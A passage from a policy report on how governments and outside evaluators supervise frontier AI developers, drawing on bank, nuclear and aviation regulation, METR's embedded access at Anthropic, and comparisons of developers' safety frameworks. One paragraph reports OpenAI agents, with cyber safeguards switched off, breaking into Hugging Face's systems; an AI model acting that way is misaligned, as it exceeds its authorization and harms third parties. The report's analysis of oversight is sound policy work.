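| Contra Costa County and Richmond | 9 sites | About 6 engineers | About 0.7 | At least every three years | 2012; Chemical Safety Board |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 54 sites | At least 2 residents per site, plus visiting specialists | Over 2 | Continuous presence | 2025; the Commission |
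| Federal Reserve, largest banks | 8 bank groups | 120 to 160 | 15 to 20 | Continuous | 2014; Bennett |
| EU AI Office | About 15 developers | Over 40 in safety; 71 with compliance | 2.7 to 4.7 | No fixed schedule | 2026; Agence Europe, Politis |
| New York DIGIT | 5 to 12 developers | 1 announced full-time hire | 0.1 to 0.2 | Quarterly written summaries | September 2026; Spangler |
| New York ASSET Unit | The same developers, and much else | Leader named; hiring under way | Unknown | Investigates suspected violations | November 2026; EconoTimes |
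| California agencies | The same developers | Part of existing agencies' work | Unknown | Quarterly written summaries, unless the developer sets another schedule | 2026; SB 53 |

These ratios are only roughly comparable, because a site is a very different unit from a company. Three people can learn a great deal about a refinery in a year, but they would struggle to follow everything that matters at OpenAI. A frontier developer is more like a bank than a plant, so the Federal Reserve's figure is probably the fairest target. Europe has roughly a sixth to a quarter as many staff per firm.

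The small number of developers has therefore led to more regulatory attention per firm in Europe. It has so far made such attention affordable in New York too, but the state has not yet hired the staff.

### What New York's developers will pay

Large frontier developers must each pay a pro rata share of DIGIT's operating expenses, so the office does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for state money. These shares might be small. In a hypothetical case where DIGIT employs 30 people at $250,000 each, including benefits, computing and office space, its budget is $7.5 million a year. Split equally, that comes to $1.5 million each for five developers, about $940,000 each for eight and $625,000 each for twelve.

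"Pro rata" could also mean in proportion to something, such as revenue. If five developers had combined revenue of $600 billion and the smallest earned $600 million, it would pay a thousandth of the budget, or $7,500, compared with $1.5 million under an equal split. The largest companies would pay nearly everything. An equal split is simpler but charges a young company as much as Google.

The number of payers is also uncertain, though Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expects only a handful. If the budget is fixed, each company that registers lowers the others' bills. Developers therefore have a modest financial reason to tell the state about a competitor that failed to register, which could help the office identify the firms it has to regulate.

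The Department of Financial Services already charges cryptocurrency companies for their supervision. In the first year, it sent each one four estimated quarterly bills and then a final bill that corrected for actual expenses, according to Dodd Frank Update. The department's digital asset unit had close to 50 employees when the billing began, according to CoinGeek. Fifty people at DIGIT would be ten for each of five developers, more than twice Europe's present ratio, and would cost $12.5 million a year at the same hypothetical cost per employee.

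A full team of 20 for every developer would cost $5 million per firm, or 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to pay. The owner of a single nuclear reactor already pays about as much. New York can fund bank-style supervision, provided the legislature and the courts accept the higher charges on developers. It will have more trouble finding 100 qualified people willing to work for a state government while the companies they oversee are hiring.

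### Several governments, the same ten firms

New York, California, Illinois and the EU all oversee largely the same companies, and more governments may join them. Chip Dispatch reports that Australia plans a regulator with binding rules for frontier developers. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet the top models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposed body was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms and is funded by them. A draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. That is $10 million for each of ten developers, twice the cost of the full team above, although the centre has other work to do.

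Suppose five governments each hire 30 people to oversee the same ten developers. Together they have 150 people, or 15 per developer, which matches the lower end of the Federal Reserve's ratio, but each government has only three per developer. Someone in each government will read the same safety framework, and perhaps none of them will have time to learn how the company really works. The developer will also have to answer much the same questions five times.

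The governments also have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so a hire by one can weaken another's team. Transformer named three of the European safety unit's early hires, and one of them came from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that New York and California create more friction by imposing overlapping duties for the same risks. The criticism is fair about reporting, because a company that has a serious incident must report it to both states, on different deadlines, and then answer separate follow-up questions from each office.

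Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. In New York, the provision covers incident reporting, and Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the developer must still send the state copies of its federal reports. So far Congress has not passed a comprehensive law that would supply such standards. Even if it did, the copies would be of little use to New York unless it had staff to read them.

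Some duplication is worthwhile. A second regulator may notice what the first one missed, and a developer would find it harder to win over five offices than one. Separate offices also protect against political challenges. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a country that relied on New York alone could lose its only specialist office in one judgment. But these benefits require each office to be competent, and five offices with three people per firm might all miss the same problem.

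Sharing information would remove some of the waste without merging any offices. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports between states over a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Narayan is mainly concerned with models that companies use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off their safeguards against high-risk cyber activity for a test.

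Other states could hardly learn about such a model from a company's website. New York's quarterly summaries might describe it, and under Narayan's proposal a state with no frontier AI law of its own could see the warning. Sharing summaries is manageable with a dozen developers, because there would be perhaps 50 a year for the whole country. It would help less with staffing, because the fifty states would still need at least one person who can tell whether a summary is any good. They would save far more work if that person's assessment were shared too. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, and developers that fear leaks will write vaguer summaries.

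## What do dedicated supervisory teams achieve, and does closeness compromise them?

Banks that get more attention from supervisors take less risk, and the best study found that they were no less profitable, so dedicated teams probably do some good. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an office devoted to Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX, and the New York Fed kept teams inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Both regulators had wide access and strong legal powers, yet neither prevented a disaster.

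### A year with a bank's supervisors

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised 12 of the 16 companies that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system in 2014. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015) found that each company's team had between 9 and 21 people, with an average of 13. About nine more people per company specialized in a particular kind of risk, such as a bank running out of cash. That makes about 22 people per company, slightly more than the estimate of 15 to 20 for the eight largest American bank groups.

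A senior officer leads the team and deals with the company's chief executive and board. Below that level, each supervisor has a counterpart at the company. For example, financial analysts meet the chief financial officer. Other team members follow the main lines of business or study how the company governs itself and pays its staff.

Most of the work is routine. In 2014, about 60 percent of staff hours went to regular monitoring and other activities, some of which were not supervision. The team can demand any report the company produces, and it receives so many that reviewers mostly look for changes. Supervisors also meet managers regularly. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", and supervisors may ask several managers the same question because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem.

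The remaining hours went to planned projects. Reviews covering several companies took 16 percent, formal examinations of a single company took 13 percent, and less formal investigations of a particular concern took 11 percent. If a project uncovers a weakness, the response can range from a written observation to a public order to stop. The risk departments, senior managers and a national committee first review serious findings. The team also rates the company and plans its own work a year ahead.

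A supervisory team at an AI developer could work in much the same way. It might read safety test results as they came in, follow the log of incidents involving AI agents, and ask the security staff and the researchers separately why the company had approved a launch. New York's quarterly summaries provide much less, since the developer writes them and decides what to include.

### Inspectors at the reactor

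The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978. The inspectors have an office at the plant and can visit almost any part of it without warning. On a normal day, an inspector checks the control room, reads the faults that workers have reported, attends a managers' meeting and walks around some of the equipment. The inspector also does set inspections, such as watching a test of the emergency generators. The Commission grades its findings by their importance to safety, and bad grades lead to more inspections.

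This system failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressurised cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Commission had considered the owner a good performer, so inspectors had visited less and asked fewer questions. The information they collected was inaccurate and incomplete. Inspectors had seen some of the signs, including rust and acid deposits, but had not recognised what they meant.

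That example is discouraging for AI because nuclear engineers already understood how boric acid corrodes steel, whereas officials inside an AI company would be looking for warning signs that nobody has yet described.

### Does more attention make firms safer?

Supervisors spend more time on firms that worry them, so a simple comparison might suggest that supervision makes firms worse. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need cases where attention varies for reasons unrelated to a firm's risk.

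In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compare banks of similar size across the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. Supervisors give extra time to the five or so largest banks in each district. A medium-sized bank can be among the largest in one district and get that extra time, while a bank of the same size in another district does not. The district borders date from 1914, so they have little to do with how risky a bank is today.

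The three economists matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. The top-ranked banks made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They didn't grow more slowly or earn lower profits. The main doubt is whether the matched banks were otherwise alike. A bank that dominates a small district may face less competition, for example, which could also make it more cautious.

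John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983, the federal regulator of savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of the 48 staff went with it, and the number of examinations fell by roughly a third. The district's savings banks then grew faster and put more money into risky property investments than similar institutions in other districts. More of them failed, and the failures were more expensive.

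The staff left because they didn't want to move house, which makes this unusually good evidence that the lost supervision caused the risk-taking. But the savings banks had special reasons to take risks. Many were already close to insolvency, Congress had just given them more freedom to invest, and the government insured their deposits. Texas, where many of them were based, also suffered a collapse in oil prices. A healthier industry might have reacted less to the same loss of examiners.

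*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, by Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend (2022), suggests that giving more attention to the largest firms can leave less for others. This third study used Federal Reserve supervisors' working hours to estimate how much each extra hour reduced a bank's risk. It found large economies of scale, meaning that a bank ten times the size needed much less than ten times the hours. It also found that after 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the largest banks, which raised the average risk across all banks. These results depend on a mathematical model that assumes supervisors divide their time sensibly between banks, so they are less direct than the evidence from Dallas.

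All three studies are about how much time supervisors spend. None compares a dedicated team with the same number of hours from officials who move between firms, so the case for dedication itself depends more on argument than on measurement. The studies also cover risks that show up in a bank's accounts within a few years, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe might leave no statistical trace.

### The FAA's Boeing office

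In 2009, the FAA created an office near Seattle to oversee Boeing. It had about 45 staff, twice as many as the average New York Fed team. The office's staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to check, on its behalf, that the company's designs met safety rules.

The FAA has long delegated work like this, because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. For the 737 MAX, it first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, a few months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

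One new feature was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing originally designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, but did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The engineers responsible for certification did not fully understand the change. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

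An international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the certification in 2019. It said that delegating a lot of work can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who were doing the FAA's checks.

The office's closeness to Boeing may have mattered too. A congressional investigation described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one over protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later.

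### The New York Fed before the crisis

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim interviewed staff and delivered an unusually frank report in 2009.

Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Supervisors tended to assume that a large bank's managers understood its risks and had every reason to control them. Some staff depended on bankers' goodwill to get information, so they avoided confrontation. One person told Beim that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

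The report was just as critical of the New York Fed's own culture. Staff were afraid to disagree with their bosses. Managers wanted a consensus before they acted, and by the time everybody agreed, the criticism was often much weaker.

This evidence comes from interviews after the event, when people already knew which risks had mattered. It also lacks a comparison with more distant supervisors, so although the New York Fed's teams did worse than they should have, it doesn't show that more distant supervisors would have done better. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had a different federal supervisor, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which also failed, had a much less intensive one.

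The New York Fed reorganised in 2011 and told senior supervisors to engage more directly with company boards. Carmen Segarra joined that year to examine Goldman Sachs and lost the job after seven months. She said the New York Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. In 2014, journalists published recordings she had secretly made of her colleagues, which at least suggested that supervisors were still reluctant to press the bank.

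### Capture and the problems that resemble it

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator gradually starts to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Sometimes the cause is money, as when officials hope for a well-paid job in the industry. It can also be social, because officials who spend every day with a company's staff may come to like them, respect their expertise and share their view of what is reasonable.

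An honest and independent supervisory team can still fail, though critics often call any failure by a close regulator capture. The team may have too few people to look at the right document, it may have delegated the check to the firm, or it may find a problem but lack the power to act on it. The best sign of capture is how managers respond to a finding. If a specialist objects and a manager with the power to act drops the matter to please the company, more staff and stronger laws will not help much.

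| Problem | Boeing office | New York Fed before 2008 | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Probably, with 45 officials for 1,500 delegated checkers | Not Beim's main complaint | Hire more, paid for by the firms |
| Too much delegation | Yes, on MCAS | Partly, through reliance on banks' own risk management | Officials keep new and critical features for themselves |
| Weak powers | No, the FAA could ground the fleet | Mostly no, it could order changes | New legislation |
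| Capture | Some evidence, from overruled specialists | Strong testimony, but no comparison | Rotation, cooling-off periods, independent second reviews |

The three American state laws delegate almost everything to developers, who write their own safety frameworks and judge their own test results. The FAA at least had detailed standards and had to certify an aircraft before it could carry passengers. New York's regulator doesn't approve models before launch, so a developer would gain relatively little by capturing it. Capture will become a bigger danger if governments let supervisors delay or block models, because a friendly official could then do much more for a developer.

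In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability, but argues that they often use that power effectively. The studies of banks support this argument. The risk-taking in the Dallas district after supervisors left also suggests that an imperfect team is better than none.

### Rotation, cooling-off and second opinions

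Bank and nuclear regulators have tried several ways of keeping close supervisors independent, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The Federal Reserve moves its lead supervisors to another company at least every five years, with occasional extensions. Resident nuclear inspectors can normally stay at a plant for up to seven years. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the New York Fed's lead supervisors had stayed only 2.3 years on average since 2000. Leaving that quickly gives a supervisor little time to be captured, but it also makes it hard to learn how a complicated company works.

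Some evidence for rotation comes from factory audits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the same factory before. That could mean they had become too friendly with the factory, although it might have fixed the problems they found on the first visit.

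Many regulators also make officials wait before joining a firm they have supervised, and in American banking senior examiners must wait a year. These rules reflect a concern that officials will go easy on future employers. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more staff left bank regulators for the industry when enforcement was heavy. This suggests that banks hire former officials mainly for their knowledge of complicated rules, and that officials can improve their job prospects by being demanding.

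Working off-site is the newest remedy. New York Fed teams cut the share of their hours spent in banks' offices from about 90 percent to about 55 percent by 2014. Remote access to the banks' systems made this possible, and managers hoped the change would help staff share information and stay independent. That is plausible, but I know of no study comparing teams' findings before and after they moved.

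The best evidence is for using second reviewers. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal officials take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners looking at the same bank. A bank can't choose whose turn it is, so the difference must come from the examiners. If only state regulators had examined these banks, many of the weaknesses that federal examiners found might have gone unrecorded.

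Extra reviewers can also weaken supervision. The staff Beim interviewed had many colleagues to review their findings, and those reviews diluted the findings. A second reviewer is more useful when able to examine the firm separately and publish or record a disagreement.

In 2019, GAO reviewed another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), in *Large Bank Supervision* (GAO-19-69). It found that the OCC's policies could reduce the risk of capture but had weaknesses, including in how examiners documented their decisions and how the OCC dealt with conflicts of interest. Good records let an outsider see whether a finding disappeared between the first draft and the final letter. GAO checked the safeguards and how well staff followed them, which is easier than measuring whether the safeguards made staff tougher on the banks.

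The small number of AI developers makes some of these remedies harder to use. A bank examiner who is barred from joining a bank they supervised can still work for thousands of others, but an AI supervisor has perhaps five large employers to choose from. A cooling-off rule that covers only the supervised company lets its closest rivals hire someone who knows its secrets, while a rule that covers all five shuts the official out of most of the industry and will put off good applicants. Rotation has a similar drawback, since each move takes a supervisor from one developer to a direct competitor.

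### Pay and expertise

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The top salary on the US government's general pay scale that year was $195,200. Bankers also earn more than their supervisors, but few industries pay ordinary technical staff more than seven times what a senior official earns.

If Lucca, Seru and Trebbi are right about why firms hire officials, the pay gap will do more damage by drawing staff away from regulators than by making them lenient. A supervisor might need a year to understand a developer, then leave for one of its competitors a few months later. Higher pay would be a better remedy for this understaffing than a longer cooling-off period. With only a dozen teams to fund, a government could afford to pay much more than usual if its pay rules allowed it.

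Expertise is a harder problem. The FAA can recruit engineers who learned about aircraft at a university or another manufacturer. But much of what a supervisor needs to know about the newest AI models exists only inside the companies that built them, which keep it secret from each other. Officials will therefore have to learn from the people they supervise, which is how the New York Fed's staff came to depend on bankers' goodwill.

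Outside experts often know people who work at the companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. Rotating METR's staff between developers would not solve this, because the friendships began before the assignments did.

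### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's independence matters because Anthropic has given it a position close to that of a bank supervisor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

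The access began the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that companies signing a White House accord had pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. Six METR employees got company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six work full time, the team is about a quarter the size of an average New York Fed team. Ten developers with the same arrangement would need 60 evaluators.

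Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes these terms.

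In November, Amodei suggested making such access a legal requirement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- limits on how fast AI can improve itself without people directing the work;
- measures to control the overall pace of frontier development.

From August to October, METR had already used close access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a person-year, compared with the 22 person-years that the New York Fed spent on an average large company in 2014.

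Even this modest effort revealed something that readers could not have learned from Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

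The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A thoroughly captured evaluator would probably not have published that second conclusion.

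The public saw little of the evidence, however. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms give it. Later reports should show how much the narrower October terms help.

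METR also accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, although it took no payment. Using the models for analysis is probably more of a concern than the value of the free access, because an evaluator who uses a developer's model to analyse evidence about that developer has to trust the model's work or spend scarce time checking it.

SE Gyges made three objections to the September plan: METR is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The last is the most serious. A bank that dislikes a finding cannot expel the Federal Reserve's examiners. METR can also tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it cannot order the company to act. Amodei's November proposal could solve the withdrawal problem by making access compulsory, but it would still need to give somebody the power to act on the evaluators' findings.

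Other critics object to companies having so much influence over their own oversight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the plan. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November version "regulatory capture". He presumably meant the term in its older sense, in which established firms shape the rules to keep out competitors.

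In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for embedded evaluators, whose main task is to verify that a company follows its safety practices, because a company could follow inadequate practices perfectly and still build something dangerous.

Who chooses and pays the evaluators may matter as much as how close they are to the developers. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who work on behalf of the companies that build the systems. Developers will also hire the auditors that Illinois requires. In the factory study, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit.

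Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a remedy with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

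New York could copy much of this cheaply. Its frontier AI office could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from the fees it charges developers. It could also require the evaluators to send it their full evidence in confidence and publish a redacted version. Developers would keep their secrets from competitors, and officials could investigate what METR saw at Anthropic but could not publish.

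## What can a regulator learn by comparing all the developers side by side?

An evaluator who works only inside Anthropic can find out whether the company keeps its promises, but not whether a rival has already solved a problem that Anthropic considers too hard. Officials who put the same question to every developer can find out both. They learn which company differs from the others, and which safeguards are practical, as shown by a developer already using them. But ten companies are far too few to show how often accidents happen, and comparing them can make a mistake look acceptable if they all make it.

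### One question for every firm

Bank supervisors call this a horizontal review. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, which describes how the Fed oversees the largest banks, defines a horizontal examination as one that covers two or more firms and a single narrow subject. One team can examine every firm, or the supervisors assigned to each firm can work from a shared plan. A single team will probably be more consistent, but the assigned supervisors already know where in their firm to look.

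Suppose an AI regulator wanted to know how developers decide that a new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. If it followed the Federal Reserve's procedure, the review would go roughly like this:

1. Officials write a plan that lists the questions and defines the terms. They decide who counts as a novice, what counts as help, and whether to compare the model with a search engine or with last year's chatbots.
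2. They send every developer the same letter asking for the same evidence, such as test protocols, raw results, the memo that approved the launch and any objections from staff.
3. They interview the people responsible and check a sample of the results, perhaps by rerunning some tests on every model with the same time and budget.
4. The examiners write up what they found, including their disagreements, and a panel of experienced supervisors goes through all the companies together.
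5. Each developer gets a letter with its own results and a list of what it has to fix.

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, but without it a developer with a strict supervisory team would look worse than one with a lenient team. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) makes one leadership group in each supervisory programme responsible for applying the same criteria to every bank.

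The Federal Reserve examines banks individually when supervisors already understand the range of practice in the industry. Nobody understands the range of practice in AI safety that well, so it is sensible for a new regulator to start by comparing developers. There are only ten, so the regulator can compare all of them instead of a sample.

### Nineteen banks in ten weeks

The best-known horizontal review is the American bank stress test of 2009. Investors did not trust banks' own estimates of their losses, so regulators examined all 19 American bank groups with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained the method in a speech a few days after the results came out (Bernanke 2009, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*).

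Every bank estimated its losses and income over two years under the same two economic scenarios, one in line with forecasts and one much worse. Regulators gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 7 to 8.5 percent for first mortgages in the worse scenario. A bank could use a rate outside the range if it had evidence that its own loans were different.

Supervisors then challenged the estimates. They collected details of each bank's mortgages in a standard format, ran them through their own statistical models and looked for outliers. Bernanke said outside analysts could not have done this because they lacked the supervisors' access.

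The results varied a lot between banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), KeyCorp would lose 3.4 percent on first mortgages in the worse economic scenario and Wells Fargo 11.9 percent. The 19 banks together would lose about $600 billion. Ten of them needed $185 billion more capital in all, but asset sales, share conversions and better-than-expected earnings had already reduced the gap to about $75 billion. By the November deadline, nine of the ten had filled their gaps, and the Treasury later put more money into the tenth, GMAC.

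The Treasury had promised from the start to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. That promise must have calmed investors too, so the comparison wasn't the only cause. Still, the regulators liked the method enough to keep it. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Program Operating Manual* (2026) describes an annual horizontal assessment of the largest banks' capital plans.

More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the 2009 test for ten weeks. If they all worked full time, each bank took about 79 person-weeks. At that rate, reviewing ten AI developers would take about 790 person-weeks, or 20 weeks for the entire 40-person safety unit of the European AI Office. A review of one narrow subject should take much less time.

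Bank supervisors can add up a bank's losses on mortgages and credit cards and compare the total with its capital, because all are in dollars. AI regulators would have no comparable unit for adding a model's skill at hacking to the weakness of its developer's security.

The Federal Reserve has become less keen on horizontal reviews. In April 2026, its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) told staff to stop doing them at large banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. It also told staff to grade banks against the regulator's expectations, not against the best bank in the group. An AI regulator could easily copy the first instruction, but to follow the second it would need expectations that it has not yet written.

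### Five definitions of a dangerous model

Outsiders already compare developers' safety frameworks. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the 12 companies that had published a framework. All 12 promised safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. Nine defined dangerous capabilities that would require new precautions, and eight said when they would stop developing a model.

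Only seven companies promised to try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, so the companies' own test results are hard to compare. The same model will look less dangerous if testers have a week and a few simple questions than if they have three months, specialised tools and a version of the model with its refusals removed.

Five companies almost certainly count as large frontier developers. METR found that four of them had frameworks with a commitment to bring out their models' full abilities, a schedule for testing and conditions for halting development. It found none of these in the framework of the fifth, xAI.

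The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI's adds AI that improves itself and Google DeepMind's adds manipulation and models that work against their developers. All five cover biological weapons, but their thresholds differ. The table paraphrases wording that METR collected and includes Microsoft because its definition is unusually detailed.

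| Developer | What the model would have to do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a weapon | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
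| Meta | Let small groups with low or moderate skills succeed at complex biological or chemical work | Whatever only frontier AI makes possible |
| Microsoft | Meaningfully help someone with a science education make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one | Not stated in the threshold |

The last column matters most, because OpenAI and Meta could honestly test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A model might help a biology student a great deal, but no more than several older chatbots already do. It could easily cross OpenAI's threshold, because those chatbots did not exist in 2021. It might not cross Meta's, because the older chatbots would also have made the attack possible.

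The American laws let each large developer define its own thresholds. Europe's code of practice requires risk tiers that are measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. This makes companies easier to compare, though they can still put their tiers in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks also differ in how often companies test and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some frameworks include deleting a model's weights as a possible response, while others go no further than a pause.

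*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a procedure for comparing thresholds across companies and auditing them independently. Companies could keep stricter thresholds of their own. The procedure's weak point is enforcement, which would need an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences.

### Grades from outside

Other groups grade the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34 percent) and Cohere lowest (8 percent), with a median of 18 percent.

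Their most useful number for a regulator is 51 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 already followed on each criterion. That is one and a half times Anthropic's score, and reaching it would require no new practices. A developer can hardly say a precaution is impossible when a competitor has already committed to it, but an official who has seen only one company would not be able to point this out.

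The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' behaviour as well as their written policies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. In the July edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth.

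The Index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain red lines. One retreat could be a company's honest change of mind, but four suggest competitive pressure that no single company can resist, which calls for a different response from a regulator. METR's survey now seems out of date, since it credits all four companies with conditions for halting. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

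Grades like these depend on the graders' opinions and on what companies choose to publish. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, which is easier to judge than whether it was good or whether the company kept it. For the previous edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) told companies to leave confidential information out of their survey answers because it planned to publish the answers in full.

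A supervisor could compare information that these graders never see. Wills mentions abilities that a company has discovered but not announced, and the ways developers use AI in their own work. New York lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. An official who read all the unredacted versions could tell whether one company had redacted what another published.

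### The same test on different models

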